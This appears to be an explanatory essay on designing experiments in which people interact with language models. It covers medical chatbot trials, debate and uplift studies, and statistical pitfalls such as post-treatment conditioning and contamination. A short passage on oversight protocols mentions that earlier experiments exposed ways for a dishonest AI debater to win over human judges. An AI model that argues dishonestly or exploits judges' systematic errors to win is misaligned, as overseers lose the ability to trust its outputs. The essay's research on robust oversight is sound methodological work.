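# Experimental design when the human participant is part of the algorithm

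## How a person becomes part of the system being tested

Large language models (LLMs) are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Researchers usually test them with a benchmark, a fixed list of questions with known answers. Every model answers the same questions on its own and gets a score. In an interactive evaluation, a person and an AI system respond to each other, so the test material is created during the test. The person becomes part of the system being tested, because what they type next depends on the system's last reply. Two systems that start from the same opening message can therefore end up in quite different conversations. People also learn, get bored, misread things and differ from one another, so experiments that include them need methods that come mostly from statistics and laboratory psychology.

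In *Interactive Evaluation Requires a Design Science*, Xuan, Song and colleagues (2026) count a test as interactive only if what the system encounters next depends at least partly on what it did before, and this dependence matters for the verdict. A dialogue with several turns fails this requirement if the experimenter wrote the later messages in advance. Their definition also covers systems that operate software with nobody present. They still see a place for fixed benchmarks, which take few resources to repeat and put every system through the same test.

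*What Do We Expect from LLMs?* (Wang, 2026) mapped 14,767 papers that introduce or update tests for language models. The share of tests that were interactive rose from 9.5% in January–August 2024 to 28.2% in the same months of 2026. Wang's interactive category includes feedback from software as well as from people, so the rise doesn't show that more people are taking part. Direct scoring by human judges fell from 9.8% to 4.7%.

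### The interaction loop

A medical example from Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late*, makes the steps concrete.

1. **User message.** A patient types "throwing up feel sick maybe food poisning."
2. **Reply.** ChatGPT's real answer to this message, in July 2026, gave advice on fluids and bland food, then a list of warning signs, and only at the very end four questions, one of them about major medical conditions.
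3. **Next message.** Hua and colleagues imagine a patient who reads to the end and mentions a "sugar problem", a skipped insulin shot and strange breathing. Together these suggest diabetic ketoacidosis, an emergency. A patient who feels too ill to read that far may close the chat after the part about toast and bananas.
4. **Final decision.** After some number of rounds the person stays home, sees a doctor or calls an ambulance.
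5. **Score.** The experimenter compares the decision with the correct one.

Let *x* be the situation, *h* the person and *a* the AI system. The person's message at turn *t* is *m*ₜ = *h*(*x*, everything exchanged so far), the reply is *r*ₜ = *a*(*m*₁, …, *m*ₜ), and the decision is *d* = *h*(*x*, the whole conversation). The score is computed from *d*, so it depends on both *h* and *a*. On a benchmark, the system gets *x* directly, so the score depends only on *a*(*x*).

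A fixed script breaks this loop at step 3. Hua and colleagues wrote four cases as scripts of two to four patient messages and ran them through three models. The scripts supplied the decisive facts whether or not the model asked for them, so a model that never asked about diabetes still got the information. They therefore reran two of the cases with a simulated user, a second language model that played the patient and answered only the questions it was asked. In 9 of the 12 scripted conversations without special instructions, the first reply gave home-care advice before the patient had answered anything. In a script the next message comes anyway, but a real patient might end the conversation after getting that advice.

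A model's score can be much lower when a person uses it than when it is tested alone. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 1,298 people in the UK. Participants read a written medical scenario, chose one of five courses of action from self-care to an ambulance, and named the conditions they had in mind. When the researchers gave the full scenario directly to three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+), the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average. People using the same models named one in less than 34.5% of cases.

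In the transcripts, the models mentioned a relevant condition 66% to 73% of the time, depending on the model. So accuracy fell by about 26 points because the models were working from what people typed, which was often less than the scenario contained. It fell by at least another 34 points between the chat and the person's final answer. Of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, 16 opened with only part of the needed information, and the person added symptoms later in only 7 of those. The models' replies also varied. Two people described a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but one was told to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care. The 94.9% figure measured a chatbot given a well-written case description, not a person using a chatbot. The study used 2024 models, and the gap between the two may be a different size with current ones.

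One model's lead over another can shrink when people use them. *ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) put the same 396 exam questions to two models alone, to people alone, and to people with a model. Alone, GPT-4o beat the much smaller Llama-3.1-8b by 25 percentage points. With users, the lead shrank to 9 points when people went straight to the chatbot, and to 5 when they first tried the question themselves. Chang and colleagues point to two opposing effects: users leave things out of their prompts, which lowers accuracy, and they sometimes catch a model's mistakes, of which the weaker model made more. The order of models can also change. *Mind the Gap! Static and Interactive Evaluations of Large Audio Models* (2025) compares 20 fixed benchmarks with users' preferences in live interaction, and none of the 20 ranked the models exactly as the users did.

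### Three roles for the person

Bean's participants were *users*. They supplied the system's inputs and made the decision at the end.

A person can also be a *judge*, whose verdict is the protocol's output. A protocol is the full procedure under test: the AI system, the person's role and the rules of their exchange. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested debate, in which two debaters argue for opposing answers and a judge decides. One copy of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for a true statement about a little-known scientific or technical development, and another copy argued for a false one. Each had three turns of at most 100 words. Judges without expertise picked a statement before reading the debate and again afterwards, and their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. The whole project used 507 people across five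 versions of the experiment.

These judges read finished transcripts, so nothing they thought could alter the debaters' words. Judges start to influence the arguments if a developer later uses such verdicts as a training signal. Training then pushes the model towards whatever wins verdicts, so the judges' habits, good and bad, shape the next round of arguments.

The remaining role is the *stand-in*, a person who performs a step meant for a machine. The research organisation Ought (2020) tested whether a group can evaluate an argument when it divides the work into small steps and each person has little context. Ought's long-term interest was in AI systems that work this way, but people did all the steps in the experiment. Participants could tell true claims from false ones better than chance only when the work was split, with one or two levels of splitting. However, judgments varied so much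 from person to person that the result depended on how Ought combined them.

Researchers can use people as stand-ins to try a procedure before any machine can carry it out. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019) proposed debates with human debaters for this reason. However, a machine may do the step differently than a person would. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael et al., 2023) compared hired human debaters with AI ones. The humans were more skilled, and using them improved results under debate but worsened results under consultancy, where a single expert argues for one answer that may be wrong. A comparison between the two protocols therefore depends on who is arguing.

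### Why alignment research needs these tests

Alignment research tries to make AI systems reliably do what people want, and much of current training relies on people's judgments of a model's outputs. The model learns the mistakes in those judgments too. Random mistakes are fairly harmless because combining judgments reduces them. If five raters are each right 60% of the time, independently, their majority is right 68% of the time, and more raters push that higher. But if some class of questions misleads people in the same way, so that each rater is right only 40% of the time, the majority of five is right 32% of the time, and adding raters makes it worse. Work on the model alone won't reveal which questions these are.

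In its *Cognitive Science* agenda, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, asks for work on designing evaluation so that systematic human error does less damage. It lists sources of this error, including idiosyncratic prior beliefs, limited attention, flawed reasoning and moral blind spots. It suggests that pooling several raters' answers, letting raters discuss, giving them more time, or weighting their answers by confidence could help.

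AISI also wants researchers to run oversight protocols with people. An oversight protocol is a procedure meant to help people judge the work of an AI that knows more than they do. Where language models cannot yet carry out a protocol, AISI suggests that human participants take their place. The agenda includes designing these studies as a research problem, along with running small trial experiments to improve later ones. As a reason for this work, AISI cites earlier OpenAI experiments with people, which exposed ways for a dishonest debater to win. It also proposes testing newer debate rules that existed only in theory when it wrote the agenda, and checking whether small changes to a protocol's inputs drastically change its outputs.

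### The vocabulary of experiments

One of Bean's participants reads a scenario about a sudden headache. Her answer would be *Y*(1) with a chatbot and *Y*(0) with whatever she normally uses. Statisticians call these her *potential outcomes*, and the chatbot's effect on her is *Y*(1) − *Y*(0). Nobody can observe both, because she can read the scenario for the first time only once. An experiment can estimate the average effect over many people by giving some of them the chatbot and the others the alternative. The people given the alternative are the *comparison group*, or control group.

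If participants chose their own group, the chatbot group might attract confident young people who would have scored differently anyway. *Random assignment* leaves the choice to chance, so the groups differ in age, medical knowledge and everything else only by luck, and the difference between their average results is a fair estimate of the average effect. Bean and colleagues randomly assigned people to one of three models or to a comparison group that could use any source, mostly search engines and trusted health websites. The comparison group had 1.76 times the chatbot users' odds of naming a relevant condition. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so if one in three chatbot users succeeded (odds of 0.5), about 47% of the comparison group would have. Without a comparison group, the chatbot users' results would still have looked disappointing, but nobody would have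 known that people did better with ordinary web searches.

In a *between-subject* design like Bean's, each person experiences one condition. In a *within-subject* design, the same person experiences both, which removes the differences between people from the comparison and usually allows a smaller sample. But the first condition can affect behaviour in the second, so Chang and colleagues used both designs. Some participants answered a question alone and then with the chatbot, which gave a more precise measure of what the chatbot added. Others went straight to the chatbot, because the researchers suspected that a prior attempt would change how people used it.

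A *confidence interval* shows how far chance in sampling could have moved a result. Carro's 57.6% corresponds to 53 correct judges out of 92. The standard error is √(0.576 × 0.424 / 92), or about 0.052, and 1.96 standard errors either way give a 95% interval from roughly 47% to 68%. If researchers repeated the study many times, about 95% of intervals built this way would contain the true value. This interval includes 50%, the accuracy of coin-flipping. The rise from 41.3% is still statistically significant (p = .028, so chance alone would rarely produce a change this large) because the test compares each judge's second answer with the same judge's first.

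Wide intervals are easy to misread. Carro and colleagues also asked a separate group about a related claim instead of the one debated, and that group's accuracy was 58.4%, a difference of 0.8 points with an interval from −15.0 to +13.3. They read this as a sign that the benefit of debate transfers to related questions. That reading seems generous, because the interval includes a substantial loss and the second group was not significantly better than chance.

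*Statistical power* is the probability that a study will detect an effect of a given size if the effect exists. Carro and colleagues calculated that they needed at least 200 participants for 80% power, assuming a medium-sized effect. Detecting a smaller effect takes far more people. For two separate groups with accuracy near 50%, each group needs about 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.25 / *d*² people, where *d* is the difference to detect. Detecting a difference of 21 percentage points therefore takes about 90 people per group, while detecting a difference of 10 points takes about 390.

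A study with plenty of statistical power can still answer the wrong question. In *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who had run uplift studies, experiments that measure how access to an AI system changes human performance relative to a comparison group. They sorted the problems the interviewees reported by three kinds of validity.

A study has *internal validity* if it supports a causal conclusion for its own participants. This suffers if people in the comparison group secretly use a chatbot, or if one condition drives more people to quit. Bean and colleagues checked for uneven dropout. In their study, 101 people left partway through the experiment, between 20 and 30 from each group, and there was no evidence that leaving was linked to the condition. A study has *construct validity* if its treatment and measurements match the ideas they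 represent. If a developer updates the model halfway through, the treatment "access to this model" covers two different versions.

*External validity* is whether a result holds for other people, settings and times. Bean's participants worked from written scenarios, without the pain or fear of a real emergency. One of Paskov's interviewees described a harder version of the problem in safety work, where studies measure how well people use an AI system now, but the decision to release it often depends on how well they will use it after a few years of practice.

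## What the experiment measures when every conversation is different

Everyone in a drug trial's treatment group takes the same pill, but people in the same group of an interactive evaluation read different texts, because each reply depends on what that person has typed. The treatment they share is the system's rule for turning the conversation so far into a next reply. This rule depends on the model, the developer's standing instructions and the setting that controls how much the wording varies, so changing any of these changes the treatment.

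An *estimand* is the exact quantity that an experiment sets out to estimate. Let μᵢ(A) be the expected outcome for user *i* if she talks to system A, and μᵢ(B) the expected outcome if the same user talks to system B. ("Expected" because the same message, sent twice, can get two different replies.) The estimand is the average difference over all *N* users:

Δ = (1/*N*) × Σᵢ [μᵢ(A) − μᵢ(B)]

This formula does not hold the conversation constant. If A asks a question where B gives advice, the user's answer, A's use of that answer and the user's final decision all count towards A's effect. Random assignment still gives a fair estimate of Δ.

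Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, describe the causal path in a simpler case, where a doctor may see an algorithm's recommendation before deciding about a patient. The patient's outcome is *Y*(*D*(*Z*)), where *Z* is whether the doctor sees the recommendation and *D* is the doctor's decision. They assume that the algorithm can affect the patient only by changing that decision. A perfectly accurate tool therefore has no effect if doctors ignore it, and a null result sometimes means that the tool gives good advice in an unhelpful way. Their framework covers a single recommendation, and they note that many language models fall outside it. A chatbot makes the path longer because its replies change what the user types, which changes its later replies, before anyone makes a decision.

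### Two systems that tie on every recording

Suppose one symptom settles a diagnosis. Users mention it 40% of the time without being asked and 90% of the time if the system asks. Systems A and B are equally good at diagnosis. Each is right 90% of the time if the user has mentioned the symptom and 20% of the time otherwise. The only difference is that A always asks about the symptom and B never does.

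With live users, A is right 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 83% of the time. B is right 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 48% of the time. So Δ is 35 percentage points.

If both systems receive the same fixed set of recorded user messages, A still asks its question, but the next message is the same whether or not it asked. If a share *q* of the recordings contains the symptom, both systems score 0.2 + 0.7*q*, so they tie for any *q*.

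| Test | A | B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live users | 83% | 48% | 35 points |
| Messages recorded from A's users | 83% | 83% | 0 |
| Messages recorded from B's users | 48% | 48% | 0 |
| Live users, only conversations with the symptom | 90% | 90% | 0 |
| Live users, only conversations without it | 20% | 20% | 0 |

More recordings don't help, because even a million would only give a more precise estimate of zero. A live experiment needs only about 32 people per group to detect a difference of 35 points, according to the sample-size formula given earlier.

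The 35-point difference also depends partly on who the users are. Suppose they were nurses, who volunteer the symptom 80% of the time. A would still score 83%, but B would score 76%, and the difference would shrink to 7 points. An estimand is therefore incomplete unless the researcher specifies which users the average covers.

*SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar experiment with real, messier conversations. The researchers offered chatbots to users of the Fitbit health app, and 13,917 people completed at least one conversation about symptoms they actually had. The researchers randomly assigned each person one of five versions, all running on Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. One version, like B, let users decide what to say. Two asked the standard questions doctors learn to ask, and two chose their own questions. Every version produced a list of possible diagnoses,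 which the researchers counted as accurate if the first five included the diagnosis the participant later reported getting from a doctor.

The versions with standard questions were accurate in 77.5% of cases and those that chose their own questions in 72.1%, a difference that chance could explain (p = .235). All four beat the user-guided version. Breda and colleagues report an average of "27.57% higher accuracy", which puts the user-guided version at about 59% if the increase is relative and about 47% if it is in percentage points. The advantage is large either way. However, the score covers only the chatbot's list, not what people did with it afterwards.

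### Replay, yoked controls and second readers

*Replay* means feeding a system messages recorded in an earlier conversation, in place of a live user. Every system gets the same input, and the researcher pays for the users only once. But the messages stop making sense once the new system replies differently from the old one. *Audio MultiChallenge* (2025), a test for systems that hold spoken conversations, avoids replay because of this problem, which it calls conversation drift. It instead gives each system the same fixed context, a conversation that includes both sides' turns, and scores only the system's reply to the last message.

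A fixed context tests only what a system does next from a given point. Hua and colleagues, for instance, scored models on behaviours such as asking key questions first and correcting an unsafe plan. In the example, a fixed context could show that A asks about the symptom and B doesn't. It couldn't show how much the question helps, because that depends on the rise from 40% to 90%, which comes from how people respond.

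Recordings can still supply part of the answer. By replaying some messages with the symptom and some without it, a researcher learns that both systems reach 90% accuracy with it and 20% without it. A live experiment shows that 40% of users mention the symptom when the system doesn't ask and 90% do when it asks. Asking therefore raises the share of users who mention the symptom by 50 points, and mentioning it raises accuracy by 70 points, which explains the overall gain of 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35. This calculation assumes that a symptom is as useful when the system has to ask for it as when the user volunteers it.

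*TurnFlow* (2026) compares several of these methods on the same 200 test cases, with language models playing the users. Systems passed 32.5% of cases when they wrote only the final answer to a recorded conversation, 35.0% under replay, and 36.5% with a simulated user that reacted to them. The pass rate rose to 43.5% in a fourth version, where templates presented the required information in fixed wording. *TurnFlow* warns that this increase should not be read as better user simulation. The templates make the task easier because they never omit information or state it vaguely. The gap between replay and the reactive user is only 3 cases out of 200, too few to say that the two methods differ here. Even a tie would not show that replay is safe in general, because the size of its error depends on how much the systems differ in what they get users to say.

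Psychologists have long used a *yoked control* to separate the effect of what a person receives from the effect of the person's influence over it. One participant receives the sequence that another produced. In the classic version, each rat in one group could end a mild shock by turning a wheel, while its partner in a second group got the same shocks but had a wheel that did nothing. Any difference between the groups then came from having control.

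For a chatbot, the yoked participant would work on the same medical scenario as her partner and receive the replies that A gave to the partner, whatever she typed. If the partners did better on average, that would suggest that replies help more when they answer one's own words. But this design can't measure the value of A's question, because the yoked participant would receive the diagnosis A had already made for her partner. In the example, that diagnosis would be right 83% of the time even if she never mentioned the symptom. People also notice when they ask about painkillers and get a reply about a stiff neck. Yoking works better for things that people can receive without noticing that they were meant for someone else, such as the number of reminders or the length of a delay.

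A third option is to give finished transcripts to a second panel of readers. This keeps some of what replay loses, because live users produced the transcripts. The symptom appears in 90% of A's transcripts and only 40% of B's, so equally skilled readers would diagnose 83% of A's cases and 48% of B's. But if two groups of readers get the *same* transcripts, the comparison measures only how well they draw conclusions from them.

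Breda and colleagues made the second kind of comparison for 517 conversations. Doctors read each transcript and listed their own diagnoses, and another doctor judged the lists without knowing who had written them. The chatbot's lists were more accurate, with an odds ratio of 2.56. Breda and colleagues acknowledge that the doctors might have obtained different information if they had run the interviews themselves. They expect the effect to be subtle, partly because the chatbot also did better on the conversations that raters thought contained enough information. This reply is weak because a doctor's advantage in an interview would lie in turning poor conversations into good ones, which can't be seen in conversations that were already good. The result supports a claim about reading transcripts, but not the conclusion that the system's "end-to-end real-world performance is superior" to that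 of doctors.

Second readers also can't report what the conversation was like for the person in it. *Towards Unified Dialogue System Evaluation* (2020) notes that the common practice of paying people to rate dialogue excerpts takes less time and labour, but that only the user can say whether the conversation succeeded for them. Ibrahim and colleagues (2024) also stress in *Towards interactive evaluations for interaction harms in human-AI systems* that having people in a study doesn't make it interactive. A panel that rates single replies, for example, is still doing a static test.

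One way around the limitation is to collect judgments from both participants and outside raters. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) describes a trial of three chatbots that help people prepare for a doctor's appointment. One had minimal instructions, and the other two followed a structured plan, one with standard replies and the other with concise ones. Participants rated how prepared they felt, and after two weeks they said whether they had used the topics from the chat. Three doctors also rated a random sample of completed sessions without knowing which chatbot had produced them.

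### Comparing only some of the conversations

Comparing the two systems only on conversations in which the user mentioned the symptom hides A's advantage, which comes entirely from getting more users to mention it. In the last two rows of the table, each system scores 90% when the symptom is mentioned and 20% when it isn't, so the 35-point effect disappears. Researchers can easily make this mistake with live data because it seems fair to exclude conversations in which a system never received the information.

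Statisticians call this *conditioning on a post-treatment variable*, which means comparing people who match on something the treatment changed. It can also produce an effect in the wrong direction, because the matched groups contain different kinds of people. Suppose instead that 40% of users volunteer the symptom and describe it clearly, and either system diagnoses 95% of them correctly. Another 50% mention it only if asked and describe it less well, so when they do mention it, the diagnosis is right 80% of the time. The remaining 10% never mention it. As before, a system that doesn't hear about the symptom is right 20% of the time.

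A now scores 80% overall and B scores 50%. But among conversations that mention the symptom, B scores 95% and A scores 87%. B seems better because its remaining conversations all come from people who describe their symptoms clearly. A's also include the people it had to ask, and B would have done far worse with them. Random assignment made the full groups comparable, but it doesn't guarantee that subgroups formed during the conversation are comparable too.

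The usual remedy is to compare everyone in the two groups as assigned, and to report the mention rate as a separate result. A's 90% against B's 40% is a fair comparison, and useful to B's developer. Researchers can also adjust for things they measured before the conversation, such as age or medical knowledge, since the system can't have changed them.

Excluding unfinished conversations from the analysis is a common form of the same mistake. Questions take users' time, and some systems ask many. *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025) tested one health chatbot that answered at once and added questions, and another that spent at least four turns only asking questions. If A's question made 10% of its users leave without a diagnosis, and those users counted as failures, A's score would fall from 83% to about 75%, but an analysis of only the completed conversations would still give 83%.

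In the Fitbit study, Breda and colleagues enrolled 40,000 people, of whom 13,917 completed at least one conversation. Some of the rest may never have opened the chat, which wouldn't bias the results, but others may have given up on a long interview, which could. Only 1,228 participants then reported a doctor's diagnosis, in many cases after the chatbot had suggested one. People may be more likely to see a doctor if the chatbot suggests pneumonia than if it suggests a cold. Breda and colleagues found that people who reported a diagnosis resembled the other participants in age, gender and weight. This is reassuring about who the results apply to, but the chatbots may still have influenced who reported. The benefit of asking questions is probably real, given its size, but the exact figure is less reliable than one would expect from a trial with 13,917 randomised participants.

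The appointment trial has a similar weakness, because its doctors rated only completed sessions. If confused or impatient users quit one chatbot more often, its completed sessions would look better.

### Bean's experiment in full

Bean and colleagues avoided most of these problems by scoring the final answer of everyone in each group who finished. Three doctors wrote ten everyday scenarios involving conditions such as gallstones, pneumonia, a brain haemorrhage and a common cold, and revised them until they agreed on the right course of action. Four other doctors, who hadn't seen those answers, listed the conditions they would consider, and the researchers combined their lists into an answer key. Each scenario contained irrelevant details, so participants had to decide what to pass on.

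The study ran from August to October 2024. The researchers randomly assigned 340 people to GPT-4o, 343 to Llama 3, 314 to Command R+ and 301 to the comparison group. Each person completed up to two scenarios, and data collection continued until each group had 600 responses. Two responses from the same person aren't independent, so 600 responses carry somewhat less information than one response from each of 600 people would. An outage stopped GPT-4o and Llama 3 from replying to some users, and the researchers replaced 98 participants. The outage is unlikely to have affected one kind of user more than another, but the results only describe chatbots that were working.

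| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model mentions one while talking to a user | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Model alone picks the right course of action | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |

Command R+ scored lowest of the three models when tested alone and highest in conversation with users, but the order in conversation is uncertain because the margins of error are about 6 points either way. In every chatbot group, fewer than 44.2% of users chose the right course of action after the conversation.

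The comparison group did better than the chatbot groups at naming conditions, including the more serious ones. The groups did not differ significantly in choosing a course of action. Across all four groups, 43% of those choices were right, compared with 20% for random guessing, and people in every group tended to underestimate how urgent their case was. Strictly, these comparisons estimate the effect of telling people to use a chatbot, since a few may have relied on something else.

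The drop from 94.9% to under 34.5% helps researchers find where information gets lost, but it doesn't measure the effect of any treatment on users. Only the difference from the comparison group is evidence about whether people should use these chatbots.

Many users missed a condition that the model had mentioned. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Users listed an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were correct, which is only slightly better than picking from the model's suggestions at random. The right condition usually appeared alongside wrong ones, so saying that the model "mentioned" it makes the conversation sound clearer than it was.

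Of the GPT-4o users who saw a relevant condition in the chat, at most about 53% can have reported one (34.5 / 65.7 ≈ 0.53). This percentage is fine as a description, but ranking the three models by it would be a mistake, because each model's questions and replies helped determine which of its users saw a relevant condition.

Two simpler tests failed to predict these results. The first was MedQA, a benchmark of questions from medical licensing exams. Bean and colleagues picked 236 questions on the conditions in their scenarios and compared the models' scores with their users' scores for each of the 30 combinations of model and scenario. The model's exam score was higher than its users' score for naming conditions in all 30 combinations, and higher than their score for choosing a course of action in 26. In several, a model scored over 80% on the exam questions while its users scored under 20%.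 The exam scores were also largely uncorrelated with the users' results, so a developer couldn't correct for the gap by subtracting a constant, or use the exam scores to tell which scenarios would go badly.

The second was a rerun in which GPT-4o simulated every patient. It was told to pretend to have no medical knowledge, to invent no symptoms and to keep its messages short. There were 300 conversations, ten for each combination of model and scenario. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time and chose the right course of action 57.3% of the time, both well above the rates for real participants.

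The simulated patients were also too uniform. In 26 of the 30 combinations of scenario and chatbot, all ten chose the right action or all ten chose a wrong one. Real people given the same combination disagreed with each other far more.

Bean and colleagues then checked whether scenarios that were easy for simulated patients were also easy for real ones. If so, 10 extra points of simulated accuracy should go with about 10 extra points of human accuracy. The actual difference in human accuracy was 2 to 3 points for the course of action, depending on the model, and zero or slightly negative for naming conditions. Each slope comes from only ten scenarios, and the margins of error allow a moderate relationship but exclude a one-to-one match. These results cover only one simulated patient with one short set of instructions, and other studies have tried to build better simulated patients.

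### Tests with newer models

The three chatbots are from 2024. Bean and colleagues expected newer models to do better on medical benchmarks but left open whether users would benefit. Later work only partly answers that question. Hua and colleagues tested models from 2026, but their patients were scripts or simulations. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) also looked at how health chatbots judge urgency, but it had no human participants either. The appointment trial had real users, but it measured how prepared they felt and didn't score their medical decisions.

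The closest match in design is a Chinese trial registered on Veeva's site as *the diagnostic and triage capacity of laypeople large language model collaboration*. In its plan, 6,360 members of the public answer a question about diagnosis and urgency unaided, then answer it again with either a DeepSeek model or a search engine. The first answer gives each person a pre-treatment baseline, which Bean's design lacked. The planned DeepSeek models, v3 and r1, are also well behind the current ones. None of these studies measures how accurately people make medical decisions with a model from late 2026.

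The Fitbit results are a reason to expect some improvement. They suggest that instructing a chatbot to ask questions recovers much of what users leave out, even with an older model. But users must still pick the right answer from what the chatbot tells them, and Bean's participants lost the most at that step.

### When participants choose their own dose

In Bean's study, each participant used the chatbot for one or two tasks. When a study lasts several weeks, participants also decide how much to use the chatbot, and the treatment can affect that decision. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) followed 981 people who agreed to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. Each person was randomly assigned to one of nine conditions, which combined three modes (text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice) with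 three types of conversation (personal topics, non-personal topics or a free choice of topic). At the end, participants answered questionnaires about loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use (excessive or compulsive use).

The treatments were ways of responding, and people in the same condition had quite different experiences. In the text condition, an average of 47% of the chatbot's messages to a participant were empathetic, with a standard deviation of 31 percentage points across participants. In the voice conditions, different instructions made the engaging voice more expressive in both what it said and how it said it, so the experiment estimates the combined effect of content and delivery.

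Participants spent an average of 5.3 minutes a day with the chatbot, but individual averages ranged from 1 minute to almost 28. The average was 4.35 minutes with text, 5.56 with the neutral voice and 6.16 with the engaging voice. Because participants were randomly assigned to these conditions, the differences are good evidence that voice made people talk to the chatbot for longer.

The results on loneliness and dependence are harder to interpret because the main analysis controlled for daily usage, comparing voice users with text users who had spent the same amount of time chatting. In that comparison, people with either voice were less lonely and less dependent than people with text. But voice had changed how long people chatted, so usage is a post-treatment variable, like the symptom in the worked example.

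Holding usage constant can change the sign of an estimated effect. In the main analysis, the engaging voice was associated with 0.11 points less dependence than text at equal usage. It also added 1.81 minutes of daily use. Suppose, for illustration, that each extra daily minute raises dependence by 0.10 points. The added use would then raise dependence by 0.18 points, and the total effect of giving someone the engaging voice would be −0.11 + 0.18 = +0.07, an increase in dependence. A company choosing a default voice for its users needs the total effect, but an analysis that holds usage constant leaves out the effect of the added use.

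A second problem could make voice look good even if it had no effect. Suppose people enjoy the voice versions, so that someone who isn't especially lonely chats for six minutes a day. With text, perhaps only people who badly want company chat for that long. A comparison at six minutes would then compare ordinary voice users with unusually lonely text users. Fang and colleagues reduced this problem by adjusting for loneliness at the start of the study, but that adjustment can't account for changes in people's lives during the four weeks.

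According to the paper, the starting values for dependence and problematic use were measured after the first week of chatting. Any effect the chatbot had in that week is already in these values, so adjusting for them removes it.

The study's best-known finding is that people who used the chatbot more ended the study lonelier, more dependent and with more problematic use, and spent less time with other people. Nobody assigned them to heavy use, so talking to the chatbot for longer may have made them lonelier, or people who were becoming lonelier may have turned to it more. Something else, such as a break-up or an illness, could also have caused both. The correlation therefore can't establish that daily usage "impacts loneliness", as one of the paper's headings puts it.

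The correlation can still help a company predict which users are in difficulty, because heavy users are, on average, doing worse than other people who started out equally lonely. It doesn't show that a daily time limit would help heavy users.

The study also cannot show whether using ChatGPT at all was good or bad for people, because every group used a chatbot. Participants overall became slightly less lonely over the four weeks and spent slightly less time with others, but Fang and colleagues point out that holidays or the season could explain both changes.

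To learn the effects of usage, researchers would have to randomise it, for example by assigning some people a limit of five minutes a day and others twenty. Some participants would ignore their limit, but comparing the groups as assigned would still be fair. The random assignment to voice or text also changed usage, but it can't replace this design because a voice may affect loneliness in ways unrelated to the extra minutes.

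## Comparison groups, compliance and systems that change during a study

Comparing groups as assigned is fair only if the groups receive different things. This is relatively easy to arrange in a drug trial, because the pharmacy doesn't give the drug to the comparison group. In a chatbot trial, participants in the comparison group can open a chatbot in another browser tab.

In July and August 2025, Paskov and colleagues interviewed 16 people about uplift studies, out of 53 they had contacted. The studies discussed had between fewer than 20 and nearly 5,000 participants, with a median of 110. Six of the studies were about biology, and three will probably never be made public for commercial or security reasons, so the interviews cover experience that isn't in the literature.

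Paskov and colleagues interviewed a narrow sample of 16 people, recruited partly through referrals from earlier interviewees. Fourteen worked at American institutions, only one worked at an AI company, and ten had worked on a single uplift study. The interviews are therefore a good guide to which problems occur, but not to how often they occur or how much they change a result. The interviewees also proposed the remedies, which nobody tested as part of the project.

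### What "without AI" leaves in place

One interviewee pointed out that programmers had autocomplete before they had Copilot, an AI tool that suggests code. A trial of Copilot therefore measures what the tool adds to autocomplete, or to whatever else the comparison group is allowed to use. Some of the studies gave the comparison group only ordinary internet search, while others offered human experts or different software.

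Suppose novices complete a task 30% of the time with books alone, 45% with a search engine, 50% with last year's chatbot and 55% with a new one. The new chatbot's uplift is 25 percentage points over books, 10 over a search engine and 5 over last year's chatbot. A company deciding whether releasing the new model adds to a risk needs the 5-point figure, as long as people can still get last year's model. A government asking how much chatbots have added to the risk in total needs the 25-point figure, or the 10-point figure if it assumes people already have search engines.

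Researchers who always compare a new model with the previous one can miss a large change that builds up in small steps. Five gains of 5 points may each look unimportant but add up to 25 points. One interviewee called this a "boiling frog" problem. Interviewees wanted researchers to name the technology the AI system replaces and to agree on standard comparison conditions for common settings such as academic research.

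A comparison group's behavior can change over time even if its instructions stay the same. In 2024, Bean's comparison group was free to use any source and mostly chose ordinary web searches. If someone repeated the study today, more of the comparison group would probably ask a chatbot.

### Contamination, spillover and interference

*Contamination* happens when people in the comparison group use the AI system or a similar one. *Spillover* happens when the system affects them through other participants, for example when a chatbot user passes on a tip. *Interference* is the general term for one participant's treatment affecting another's outcome, so it includes spillover. Paskov and colleagues also discuss contamination under interference, but strictly speaking it doesn't belong there, because a person who opens a chatbot changes only her own treatment.

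It matters whether people in the comparison group secretly use a chatbot or get tips from those assigned to it, because browser logs would reveal only the secret use. Suppose the chatbot raises its users' exam scores by 10 points. If 20% of the comparison group secretly use it, that group's average rises by 2 points and the trial shows a gain of 8. If none of them use it but they get tips that raise their average by 4 points, the trial shows a gain of 6.

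Interference can also make an effect look too large. For example, 100 students might compete for 50 university places, with half of the students using a chatbot. If the chatbot users win 30 places and the others win 20, the success rates are 60% and 40%, so the chatbot appears to raise success by 20 percentage points. But giving everyone the chatbot would leave the overall rate at 50%, because there would still be only 50 places. An algorithm that learns from all participants at once also allows one person's treatment to affect another's outcome.

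The interviewees suggested dealing with contamination by lending participants restricted laptops, blocking websites on the network, monitoring the comparison group's use of AI, and offering an "amnesty" after the study in which people can admit to breaking the rules without penalty. They suggested reducing spillover by bringing the groups in at different times or recruiting them from different places. Researchers can also randomise whole classes or offices instead of individuals, though this usually requires more participants.

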